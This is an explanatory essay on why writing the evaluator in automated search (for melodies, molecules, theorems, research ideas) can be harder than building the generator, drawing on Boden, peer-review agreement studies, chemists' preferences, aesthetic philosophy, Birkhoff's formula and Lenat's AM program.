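# Specifying what counts as good in an automated search, and why it can be harder than building the search

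## What the claim says and how an automated search is built

In an automated search, a computer produces many candidate answers to a problem and keeps the ones that score best. Every such search has two parts. The generator produces the candidates, which may be drug molecules, circuit layouts, conjectures, theorems, images, programs or research ideas. The evaluator scores or ranks them, and it may be a formula, a trained model, a language model with a prompt, or a person at a screen. The evaluator works from a criterion, which is a statement of what makes a candidate good that is definite enough to apply.

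In her 1998 paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden predicted that it would be easier to produce new ideas with AI than to evaluate them automatically. She argued that people struggle to identify what they value and to express it in a program, and that their values differ between cultures and change over time. Her prediction contrasts with the usual doubt about creative machines, which is whether they can produce new ideas. Ada Lovelace stated the classic version of that doubt in the nineteenth century, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

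### The loop and the scoring line

The division between generator and evaluator is easy to see in evolutionary search. The method, adapted from biology, is to make random changes to existing candidates, keep those that do best, and repeat. The procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode.

```
define score(x): a number, higher for better candidates

population = 100 random candidates
repeat 1,000 times:
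    children   = 100 new candidates, each made by vary(population)
    pool       = population + children
    population = the 100 members of pool with the highest score
return the member of population with the highest score
```

The function `vary` makes a random change in one candidate (a mutation) or joins parts of two candidates (a crossover). This run scores 100,100 candidates and returns one of them. Search pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score, and here it rises with the number of rounds and the number of children.

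The same loop can search for any kind of candidate. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, describes it in a program that evolved rules for regulating gas in a pipeline and in another that evolved pictures. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, adds a program that evolved a method for sorting numbers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop with a language model in place of `vary`.

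The scoring line is another matter. Here are toy versions of it for three subjects:

```
melody:    score(x) = share of small steps between notes
                      − share of bars that repeat an earlier bar
molecule:  score(x) = predicted binding to the target protein
                      − predicted toxicity
theorem:   score(x) = 0 if a proof checker rejects the proof of x,
                      otherwise 1 / length of x
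```

None of these lines is useful for the other two subjects, and each has its own problems. The melody line gives the top score to a plain scale, which has only small steps and no repeated bar. The molecule line depends on two predictions, so someone must first collect the measurements needed to make them trustworthy. The theorem line can rely on a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) to determine whether a proof holds, but it ranks "x = x" near the top because that statement is short and provable. The statement is also dull, and the line doesn't measure interestingness, the value researchers see in a result beyond its being true.

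Like `score`, `vary` changes with the subject. Mutating a melody means replacing a note, and mutating a molecule means swapping an atom or a bond. But writing `vary` for melodies requires only the rules for what counts as a melody, while writing `score` requires some account of what makes a melody good.

Two programs from the early decades of AI show how much those requirements can differ. DENDRAL, an expert system for analysing organic molecules, used exhaustive search to list every molecule that a given set of atoms could form. To pick out the chemically interesting ones, it needed heuristics, or rules of thumb, based on chemistry that human experts had supplied. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with its corners listed in a different order. The written proof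 is the same as the elegant one by Pappus, a fourth-century mathematician who pictured himself lifting the triangle and setting it down again in its own trace. The program found it by brute search over lists of letters. Boden points out that the program could not represent the lifted triangle or appreciate why the proof is elegant. It could assess the proof only for validity.

In the same work, Boden holds that creativity in art and creativity in science differ less in how ideas arise than in how people judge them afterwards. If so, it is much more reasonable to hope for a general-purpose generator than for a general-purpose evaluator. The general formula proposed in *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) supports this. It defines an object's creativity as a continuous function of its newness, surprise and value, with weights that differ by domain.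 Value here means the object's utility in its domain. Someone still has to work out what utility is for a melody, and how much it should weigh against surprise, before the formula can produce a number.

### The argument of 1998

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, where "valuable" can mean interesting, useful or beautiful, among other things. The idea may be new to one mind, which she calls P-creativity (P for psychological), or new in the whole of history, which she calls H-creativity. In both cases, calling an idea creative includes judging it to be valuable, so a program that produces new ideas nobody wants is not creative by this definition.

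She then separates three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as puns and poetic images do. Exploratory creativity finds ideas within a conceptual space, her term for the set of structures that a style or theory allows, such as the pieces one can write in tonal harmony or the molecules that a chemical theory permits. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, allowing structures that the old rules excluded. Her standard example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and his proposal opened up a new branch of chemistry.

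Most creative programs of the 1990s explored a space of possibilities without changing its rules, and Boden gives the difficulty of evaluation as a main reason. When a program changes the rules, the new structures may have no interest or value. This would not matter if the program could detect the poor results and reverse the change, but programmers must first express the relevant values clearly enough to implement them. A scoring function that evolves during the search doesn't remove this requirement, because the system must still be able to detect the features on which the score depends. Boden found very few programs that met the requirement. Even AM, a mathematical discovery program with rules for interestingness, often evaluated its own output incorrectly by human standards.

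Boden explains why values are hard to express by comparing tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest is recognising that a piece is an acceptable Bach fugue. Saying what we like about the fugue, in words or in code, is harder, and saying what we like or dislike about a form of music that is new to us is harder still. Even someone who has listed the criteria may be unable to justify them or explain why they matter so much, since the explanation often involves motives and emotions.

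A transformed space sits high on this ladder because the criteria for the old space no longer fit. A piece of tonal music starts in a home key and must finish in it. Arnold Schoenberg dropped that rule, which created the space of atonal music. An evaluator that rewarded a return to the home key would have worked tolerably for two centuries of music and then rejected every atonal piece.

Finally, values change from culture to culture and from one period to another, sometimes for no good reason, as in fashion. Boden notes that critics and audiences neglected or attacked even Bach, Mozart and Donne in certain periods. She grants that scientific criteria such as elegance, coherence and experimental confirmation vary less. But they too are hard to define, and scientists' judgements of what counts as a discovery depend partly on social considerations that they often do not see. Her example is the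 discovery of dinosaurs, which counted as a discovery only after several years of scientific and national negotiation.

Boden says that nothing in principle prevents future programs from containing criteria strong enough to guide a fruitful transformation. She claims only that the work is difficult, so later programs can count for or against her claim. In her description, a successful program would produce ideas that at first puzzled or repelled people, and then persuade them that the ideas were valuable.

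Boden names two bottlenecks, domain expertise and valuation. A programmer needs domain expertise to describe a conceptual space and the ways of moving through it. Valuation means judging the results. The two interact because fine judgements also take expertise. For example, the programmer of a jazz program that improvised in the style of Charlie Parker was an accomplished saxophonist. Boden thinks that without that skill he could not have identified Parker's characteristic motifs or judged whether the program was using them aptly.

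The expertise bottleneck complicates the prediction because much of it affects the generator. By 2009 Boden was calling combinational creativity the most difficult type for AI to model. A computer could combine stored concepts endlessly, but it lacked the everyday and cultural knowledge needed to produce and prune the combinations so that many of them were interesting. Producing and pruning draw on the same knowledge here, and it is hard to say which is the bottleneck.

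Transformation is also less clearly defined than the argument requires. Boden concedes that any change of rules, however trivial, makes some new structure possible, so the line between exploring a space and transforming it is a matter of judgement. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* takes up her suggestion that the highest creativity comes from transformation, and examines how a conceptual space would have to be formally defined for an experiment to test this. Someone writing an evaluator faces the narrower practical question of whether the old criteria still apply to the new candidates, and they may apply only in part.

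### Putting the value into the generator

Some programs produce work that people admire without scoring any of it. According to Boden, this is possible because a programmer can define a culturally accepted conceptual space so well that people will accept anything the program generates within it as valuable. The programmer does the evaluation beforehand, when choosing the rules.

AARON is Boden's best-known case. Harold Cohen, already a successful painter in the 1960s, worked on this series of drawing programs for more than four decades. *What is an Image?* treats image-making as a rule-following activity and describes AARON as a program that applies such rules to generate an extremely large set of "freehand" drawings. One version for portraits built a three-dimensional core from 900 control points, 300 of them for the face and head, and then drew a line around it. Random choices made each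 drawing unpredictable, while the rules kept each version's drawings in one style. AARON had no procedure for judging a finished drawing and improving it, but galleries around the world exhibited the results. Boden reports that Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one.

The architectural example is a shape grammar, a set of rules for placing and joining shapes to form a complete design. Koning and Eizenberg published one in 1981 for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses. It generates all of Wright's Prairie houses as well as new ones, and according to Boden, an informed viewer accepts every new design as belonging to the genre. The grammar also shows which decisions matter most. Much of the design depends on an early decision about the fireplace, while adding a balcony affects little else.

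The grammar guarantees only that a design belongs to the Prairie house genre. That is the lowest level on Boden's own scale, and a house can meet it and still be mediocre. The designs benefit from the esteem that Wright's style already enjoys, but the grammar doesn't rank them, so a client who wanted the best of a thousand would still need an evaluator.

A more modest program, JAPE, shows that a built-in value can be coarse and still work. JAPE produced punning riddles from nine sentence templates (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). Its developer, Binsted, tested the riddles on children, who generally found jokes from published joke books funnier. When she left out the riddles from JAPE's least successful templates, the difference disappeared. She only had to find out which templates tended to fail, which is a far smaller task than writing a function that scores jokes, though it depends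 on having very few templates.

In this approach, whatever makes the program's output reliably acceptable also keeps the program from leaving the space. AARON could draw an acrobat with one arm visible if another acrobat hid the other arm, but it could not draw a one-armed acrobat. The fact that people have two arms was spread through its drawing procedures, and Boden observes that the program had no separate statement of the form "number of arms: 2" that it could alter.

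Two artists who used evolutionary search in the early 1990s illustrate the trade-off between how widely a program varies images and how much a person must reject. Karl Sims's program could nest whole image-generating programs inside one another, and its pictures often bore no resemblance to their parents. He wrote no scoring function because he did not know which visual properties to favour, so a person looked at twelve images at a time and picked one or two for breeding. People who tried to steer towards a certain colour or shape were still dissatisfied, because unwanted features soon appeared, and Boden thinks an automatic score would not have kept bad images out either. The sculptor William Latham also selected images himself, but he allowed his program to change only numerical parameters. His images surprised him less radically, but they stayed within his own style and he could develop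 them with some discipline. Narrowing `vary` put part of his taste into the generator, so he had less to reject.

### Three meanings of "harder"

*Artificial Intelligence and its impact on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) judged that the 1998 prediction had held so far, and gave as its reason that creativity is harder to evaluate than intelligence. That reason compares two kinds of evaluation, whereas the prediction compares evaluation with generation. Whether the prediction is right depends on what "harder" means. The word has at least three senses here, and within a single project evaluation can be harder than generation in one sense but not in another.

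One sense of "hard" is human effort, measured in the hours that people who know the subject must put in before the part works. By this measure, AARON's generator was extremely hard to build. An evaluator for sorting programs is easy to build, since a few lines of code can run the candidate on a jumbled list and count how many numbers end up out of order.

Specifying what counts as good can also be harder because less of the work carries over to the next problem. The evolutionary loop can be reused in full. A proof checker can also be reused, for every theorem that someone can state in its formal language, but the melody line above serves only one taste in melody. If every new problem needs a new evaluator, writing evaluators can take more work in the long run than building the generator, even if each one is easy to write.

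"Harder" can also mean harder to check for errors. A fault in a generator often shows in its output, such as a molecule with impossible bonds. Gaps in what it can produce are less visible, and someone could look at AARON's acrobats for a long time before noticing that none of them lacked an arm. A fault in a scoring line produces a wrong number that looks no different from a right one. To catch it, someone has to judge a sample of candidates independently and compare the verdicts with the scores, which is work the score was meant to save.

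This can happen even when the goal is a plain engineering one. Boden recounts how a team at the University of Sussex used evolutionary search on physical hardware to obtain oscillator circuits. The search selected a circuit that turned out to be a primitive radio receiver, which picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on the position of the monitor, the order in which the team had set the switches, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in on a workbench. The researchers discovered this only when they investigated the circuit afterwards.

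## Finding out what the judges value and whether they agree

The Sussex team knew what an oscillator should do, and a radio receiver still passed their scoring. Nobody starts with a definition that exact for a melody or a research idea. The obvious first step is to ask the people whose judgement the evaluator should reproduce. They can usually say what they value, but their answers tend to be incomplete and sometimes misdescribe their own choices.

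In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a general reason why judges may be unable to state their criteria: "we can know more than we can tell." His example is that people can recognize a friend's face among thousands but usually can't say how. Police get round this by having a witness assemble a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi accepted that this method works, but the witness still can't say how they match the pictures to the face they remember. This is partly encouraging for someone building an evaluator, because judges who can't state a criterion may still be able to apply it to examples.

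Programmers met the same problem when they built expert systems, which apply rules obtained from human specialists. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) called the transfer of expertise to the program the bottleneck in building them. Experts rarely think concretely about the judgemental rules that guide them, and those rules almost never appear in journals, textbooks or university courses. Lenat therefore expected experts to struggle to put the rules into words even if the program had a better way of receiving them. He also pointed to a mismatch in vocabulary, as when a chemist calls a molecule ugly and the programmer has no variable for ugliness.

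The criteria that experts name can differ greatly from those that predict their choices. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 medicinal chemists which of about 4,000 fragments (small molecules used as starting points for drugs) they would be willing to develop. The researchers then trained two kinds of statistical model to predict each chemist's choices from 14 types of information, such as size, polarity and ring structure. On average a chemist named about eight criteria, while the models typically needed one or two. Every chemist named properties that were useful to neither model. One chemist listed several properties but not size, which was the best predictor of that chemist's choices.

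Some of this gap may come from the method. Properties of molecules overlap, so a model can leave out a criterion that a chemist used if another property carries the same information. The models also did not fully explain the choices. But tests on simulated choosers indicated that the method could detect at least four criteria, and the omission of size is hard to attribute to the method.

Researchers have barely begun to ask mathematicians what makes a theorem interesting. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti, 2024) describes the existing measures as speculative and proposes to survey experts. But it notes that a survey about programs that find interesting theorems requires some prior agreement on what "interesting" means. A theorem may interest people for its role in mathematics as a whole, or only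 because it suits what they are teaching.

### Sibley's argument against feature lists

Even if a judge can name the features behind a verdict in an interview, Frank Sibley's argument in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) implies that the list would not be enough to justify the verdict. Sibley distinguished features that anyone with normal senses can detect, such as pale, curved or slow, from aesthetic ones, such as graceful or delicate, which take a trained or sensitive eye. He agreed that aesthetic features depend on non-aesthetic ones. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and curving lines, and a critic does well to point them out. But Sibley denied that any set of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to make "delicate" or "graceful" the right word.

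Sibley compared these words with "intelligent". No fixed list defines intelligence either, but some facts count only in its favour, and enough of them settle the matter. The features behind "delicate" are less dependable, since the pale colours and thin lines that make one drawing delicate can make another insipid. He did allow that features can rule a word out. For example, something coloured entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

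The argument is easy to test by trying to write the rule for pottery:

```
delicate(x) = walls thinner than 2 mm
              and pale colour
              and curved outline
```

A white disposable plastic cup passes the rule. Requiring porcelain excludes the cup but still admits a laboratory crucible, which is thin, white and curved. Requiring decoration as well excludes the crucible but still admits a thin souvenir cup with a gilt slogan. Each new condition removes one wrong result but doesn't guarantee that the next will be right. The rule also rejects a dark green vase with a long, fine neck that many people would call delicate.

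Later philosophers disputed how far this goes. Peter Kivy argued in *Speaking of Art* (1973) that some aesthetic terms do have conditions. "Unified" is a plausible example, since a listener can hardly deny that a movement is unified once someone shows that all its themes grow out of one motif. If Kivy is right, it is worth checking each word in a judge's vocabulary for such conditions before giving up on rules. Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) helps explain why rules fail. Walton imagined a society that makes "guernicas", versions of Picasso's painting moulded in relief. The flat original might look cold and lifeless to people used to these versions, instead of violent. Likewise, the crucible may be delicate by the standards of crucibles. A rule for delicacy within one category is therefore more likely to hold than a rule for delicacy in general.

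Sibley's conclusion also concerns conditions that guarantee a verdict, and an evaluator can be useful without a guarantee. Sibley granted that someone without taste could learn from past cases to say the right thing most of the time. But that person couldn't notice the exceptions, and neither can a program that only applies the list.

### Unsure judges and opposed judges

The alternative is to collect verdicts on examples, and then disagreement becomes visible. It can come from vagueness, where a single judge is unsure, or from dispute, where each judge is sure and they differ. Imagine that two judges hear the same melodies four times each, mixed in with others:

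| | Judge A | Judge B | Share of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody 1 | good, bad, bad, good | bad, good, good, bad | 50% |
| Melody 2 | good, good, good, good | bad, bad, bad, bad | 50% |

An average gives both melodies the same score. Only repeated hearings show that each judge is unsure about melody 1, while the two judges consistently disagree with each other about melody 2. More verdicts or a clearer question may help with melody 1. More verdicts from the same two people won't settle melody 2, so someone has to decide whose verdict counts or build an evaluator for each judge. If there are no repeated hearings, weaker evidence can come from whether judges call a case borderline and whether they change their minds after seeing the other side's reasons.

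### Two committees for the same paper

The best-known measurement of agreement among scientists comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

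| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. That sounds respectable, but both rejected most papers, and two committees that did so at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could have remained:

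```
observed agreement = (22 + 101) / 166              = 0.741
chance agreement   = (43 × 44 + 123 × 122) / 166²  = 0.613
kappa              = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33
```

The products in the second line estimate how often both committees would accept, and both reject, if each kept its own acceptance rate but ignored the papers. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the committees got a third of the way. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. (Researchers use the same statistic to compare language models with experts.)

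Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. These figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa is 0.31. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed on a rerun. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, with no visible effect on consistency.

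*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that these remain the only two direct measurements. It estimates from public review scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The estimate is exploratory and probably low. The main version of the method gave 21.9% when tested against the 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

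A survey after the 2021 decisions gives some indication of how much of this is vagueness. The organisers showed the senior reviewers of split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, respondents said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right. The replies covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and some respondents may have stood by their decision out of stubbornness, so the 45% is only a rough estimate of real disagreement. Some splits arose instead because one committee had found a faulty proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. In a parallel survey, co-authors ranking their own joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, so unfamiliarity with the work can't fully explain the disagreement.

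Cortes and Lawrence modelled each of the 2014 scores as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. With leniency removed, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the specific part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Nobody scored the same paper twice, so the model cannot show whether reviewers would have given the same scores again.

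When a search keeps only the best candidates, agreement among judges matters most at the top of the scale, where the two committees of 2021 rarely agreed. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this agreement is 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up citations seven years later. Review scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough proxy for importance, and accepted papers differ less in score, which makes a correlation harder to find, but the results for special presentations support the same conclusion.

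### Chemists and the same compounds

The chemists who sorted fragments also agreed mainly on what to reject. Kutchukian and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of them gave the same verdict on only 8% of the compounds, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%, although the average chemist accepted 45%.

This study included repeat judgments, so it can separate chemists' inconsistency from their disagreement with each other better than the conference data can. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, chemists' choices scored 0.52 against their own earlier choices and 0.28 against other chemists' choices, so they were often unsure and also disagreed with each other. Part of the disagreement came from the question, which chemists interpreted differently. Those who said they were picking only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. A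 clearer instruction might have closed much of that gap.

Two chemists' choices both depended on ring structure, but they preferred different structures. One favoured molecules with one or two rings that were not fused together. The other disfavoured those and liked certain structures of three fused rings, which the first chemist disliked. Both would have answered "ring structure" in an interview, and a programmer would still not know which molecules to reward. Thomas Kuhn made the related point that scientists can share values and still apply them differently.

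Asking judges to choose between two compounds avoids the problem of judges having different cut-offs. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) reports doing this at the drug company Novartis, with 9 chemists in one round and 14 in the next. In each round, everyone judged the same 200 pairs, and 20 further pairs were repeats. Agreement between chemists, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was 0.40 and then 0.32. Chemists' agreement with themselves was 0.60 and then 0.59.

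If these chemists had shared one set of preferences and merely been unsure of some pairs, they would have agreed with each other about as often as with themselves. The gap between their self-agreement, roughly 0.6, and their agreement with each other, 0.3 to 0.4, is therefore a sign that their preferences differed. The gap between 0.6 and 1 reflects how unsure each chemist was. This division is rough because each chemist had only twenty repeats, and remembering their first answers could have inflated self-agreement. The researchers also deliberately kept the question ambiguous to capture gut feeling quickly, and a more specific question might have produced more agreement.

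However, specific criteria alone don't ensure that judges agree. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports agreement between human annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, of 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and keeping to the scope. Pooling all the ratings gave 0.54, which is higher than the average of the separate figures because differences between the criteria add to the pooled statistic. Someone who saw only the pooled figure could include three criteria on which the judges barely agree. Low agreement is not inevitable among experts, since mathematicians largely make the same selections.

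### Judging an idea before and after trying it

All these verdicts concern candidates as the judges saw them at the time. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested what happens when more information arrives. They started from research ideas that experts had already rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The team assigned each idea at random to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 experts, some of whom had also rated ideas in the earlier study, then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Average scores on a scale of 1 to 10 changed as follows:

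| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure but ended behind on all of them. With each idea counted once, the final difference between the groups is too small to be statistically reliable. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the other group's, and this difference is statistically reliable on all four measures. Individual ideas' scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated.

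The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper they expected to result. Afterwards they could see the results, along with missing comparisons, weak experiments and high computing costs. Much of the first rating was a forecast, which was too high for the AI ideas. This doesn't easily explain the fall in novelty scores, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how novel it is.

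The two panels of reviewers overlapped only in part. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers would weaken the correlations, but it would not lower one group's scores more than the other's. Another possible cause is that the researchers who executed six of the AI ideas replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. All the ideas were about prompting language models, so the size of the fall may differ in other fields.

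Someone asking judges what makes a research idea good could therefore ask separately how valuable the idea would be if it worked and how likely it is to work. Experiments can check the answer about likelihood, but the value is still a matter of judgement.

### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume proposed a standard for such judgements in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that rules can't determine whether an object is beautiful, but denied that everyone's taste is equally good. In his view, a good critic has sound sense, perceives fine detail, is practised, has compared many works and is free from prejudice. The standard is the "joint verdict" of such critics, wherever they are found.

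Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both praise it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the cask is empty, a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Carrying out a research idea is a little like emptying the cask, because it can show whether the judges were right. There may be no such check for a melody, in which case the only reason to trust the judges is their record on other questions.

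A familiar objection is that this is circular, because it defines good judges as those who like good works and good works as those that good judges like. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which can be argued about like any other. Kivy, in "Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle" (1967), defended this reply for some of the five qualities. One can find out how many fugues a critic has studied without first settling which fugues are good. Hume still expected qualified judges to differ in some cases. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and saw no fault in any of these preferences.

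Whoever commissions the evaluator picks the judges, and often picks people who are easy to reach. After the two trial rounds, Choung and colleagues collected over 5,000 further choices from 35 Novartis chemists. They gave each pair to only one chemist and treated the group as a single source of labels. The labels therefore reflect the preferences of one company's chemists, and the data no longer show where those chemists would have disagreed.

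Some psychologists have treated consensus as a mark of expertise, which suggests selecting experts by how much they agree. But weather forecasters agree with each other far more than stockbrokers do, perhaps because the weather is more predictable than the market. Kutchukian and colleagues tried a version of this kind of selection by picking out the seven chemists who agreed most with the group. Those seven agreed more than a random seven about which compounds were undesirable, but not about which were desirable.

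Judges can agree completely and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted papers based on their number of references. They add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation between judges can help by keeping the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

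## Writing the value down as rules or a formula

Accepting papers by their number of references would be easy to program, but it would be a poor criterion. The mathematician George Birkhoff wanted a formula for beauty that was just as easy to compute and also matched people's taste. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) he proposed M = O / C, where O is order and C is complexity. More complex objects take more effort to perceive, and order is the reward for that effort, so M is roughly the reward per unit of effort. Birkhoff meant the formula to rank objects only within a class, such as polygons or vases, and he defined O and C separately for each class.

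For polygons, C is the number of different straight lines on which the sides lie, and O is a sum of points. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

```
O = V + E + R + HV − F

V    1 if the left half mirrors the right half
E    1 if the figure looks stable
R    half the number of positions in a full turn at which
     the figure looks the same (at most 3)
HV   2 if all sides are horizontal or vertical
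F    1 or 2 for unpleasant features, such as very sharp angles
```

| | V | E | R | HV | F | O | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Greek cross | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

A Greek cross looks like a thick plus sign, and its twelve sides lie on eight lines. Under Birkhoff's formula, it is as orderly as the square but twice as complex, so it gets half the score. The square scored highest of the 90 polygons he ranked.

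The formula ranks both figures above a jagged shape with no symmetry, as most people would. But it gives 1.25 to every upright rectangle that isn't extremely thin, so it can't rank one proportion above another. Birkhoff also chose the points himself, and no experiment had shown that mirror symmetry should count exactly half as much as horizontal and vertical sides.

Psychologists soon compared the formula with people's preferences. R. C. Davis found little agreement in 1936. Hans Eysenck concluded from his own studies that people enjoy complexity as well as order, and in 1942 he proposed multiplying the two instead of dividing. With the figures above, the square would then get 24 and the cross 48, which reverses their ranking. Birkhoff's ingredients may have been reasonable even if he was wrong that complexity should lower the score, but he could not have discovered that error by inspecting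 the formula.

### AM's rules for interestingness

AM, the mathematical program that Boden cited for misjudging its own output, used hundreds of rules instead of one formula. In *AM*, his doctoral thesis at Stanford, Lenat (1976) set out to model how mathematicians decide what to study. The program had no goal to reach and could not prove anything. It began with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with some 25 slots for its definition, examples, conjectures and so on. Most slots were empty at the start, and AM worked by filling them in. One slot held the concept's worth, a number between 0 and 1,000.

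AM kept an agenda of tasks it could do next, such as finding examples of a concept. A heuristic could add a task only by giving a rated reason for it, and AM always carried out the task with the highest priority. According to *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey of five such programs by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, the priority depended on the number of reasons and a weighted sum of their ratings. Reasons for being interested in the concept counted for more than reasons for filling in a particular slot of it, such as its examples.

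Lenat estimated that several thousand tasks were possible at a typical moment and that about six of them were sensible, so the program relied heavily on this ranking to choose among them. A run covered only about 200 tasks before the program ran out of memory.

Some of the heuristics scored concepts for interestingness. The table gives three of them in Colton and colleagues' paraphrase, with a case that each handles well and one that it would handle badly if applied literally:

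| Rule | Handles well | Handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| A concept is dull if several attempts find few examples | Numbers with no divisors: there are none | Odd perfect numbers: nobody has found one, and mathematicians still want to know whether any exist |
| A concept is interesting if all its examples have a rare property | Numbers with exactly three divisors: all are squares | Squares of even numbers: all are squares by definition |
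| A concept is more interesting if AM has derived it in several ways | Multiplication, which AM reached by several routes | "Timberline", a relation between triangles that AM kept deriving and mathematicians have never needed to name |

(Two triangles are in the timberline relation if they share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel. It turned up when Lenat gave AM some concepts from plane geometry.)

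Colton and colleagues count 43 rules for scoring a concept, and 33 of them pass on a score from somewhere else instead of detecting interestingness directly. One, for example, makes a concept interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept. Such rules can keep a search on a good topic, but they can also spread an early mistake.

### How AM reached the prime numbers

AM started without numbers. When it searched for pairs of equal sets, it found very few, so it applied a heuristic for loosening any concept with few examples. This turned equality into "has the same length as", and from there AM reached numbers and multiplication. It then reversed multiplication to get the ways of factoring a number, which led to the number's divisors.

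Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors:

| Divisors | Examples found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | conjecture that there are none |
| 1 | only the number 1 | conjecture that there are no others |
| 2 | 24 | no pattern at first |
| 3 | 11 | all are squares |

In the next task, AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Each root had exactly two divisors. For example, 169 has three divisors and its root, 13, has two. In every case tried, squaring a number with two divisors also gave a number with three. AM estimated the probability of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the interestingness of all three concepts. "Divisors of" went from 300 to 400, numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700. The user then told the program to call the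 numbers with two divisors "primes".

AM's starting concepts did not include primes, and a general rule about unexpected connections was enough to pick them out. But at the end of this task, AM rated the squares of primes above the primes themselves. The ranking improved only with further work, when AM found that every number greater than 1 seemed to be the product of a unique collection of primes.

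AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and labelled it "cute but useless" because one of its rules favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operation that had produced it. AM had derived primes from divisors, so conjectures about multiplying primes scored well and those about adding them did not. Lenat agreed with the verdict. Many mathematicians would disagree, because number theorists have worked on the conjecture since the eighteenth century. The conjecture may indeed have little use, but the rule gave no credit for being easy to understand and very hard to prove.

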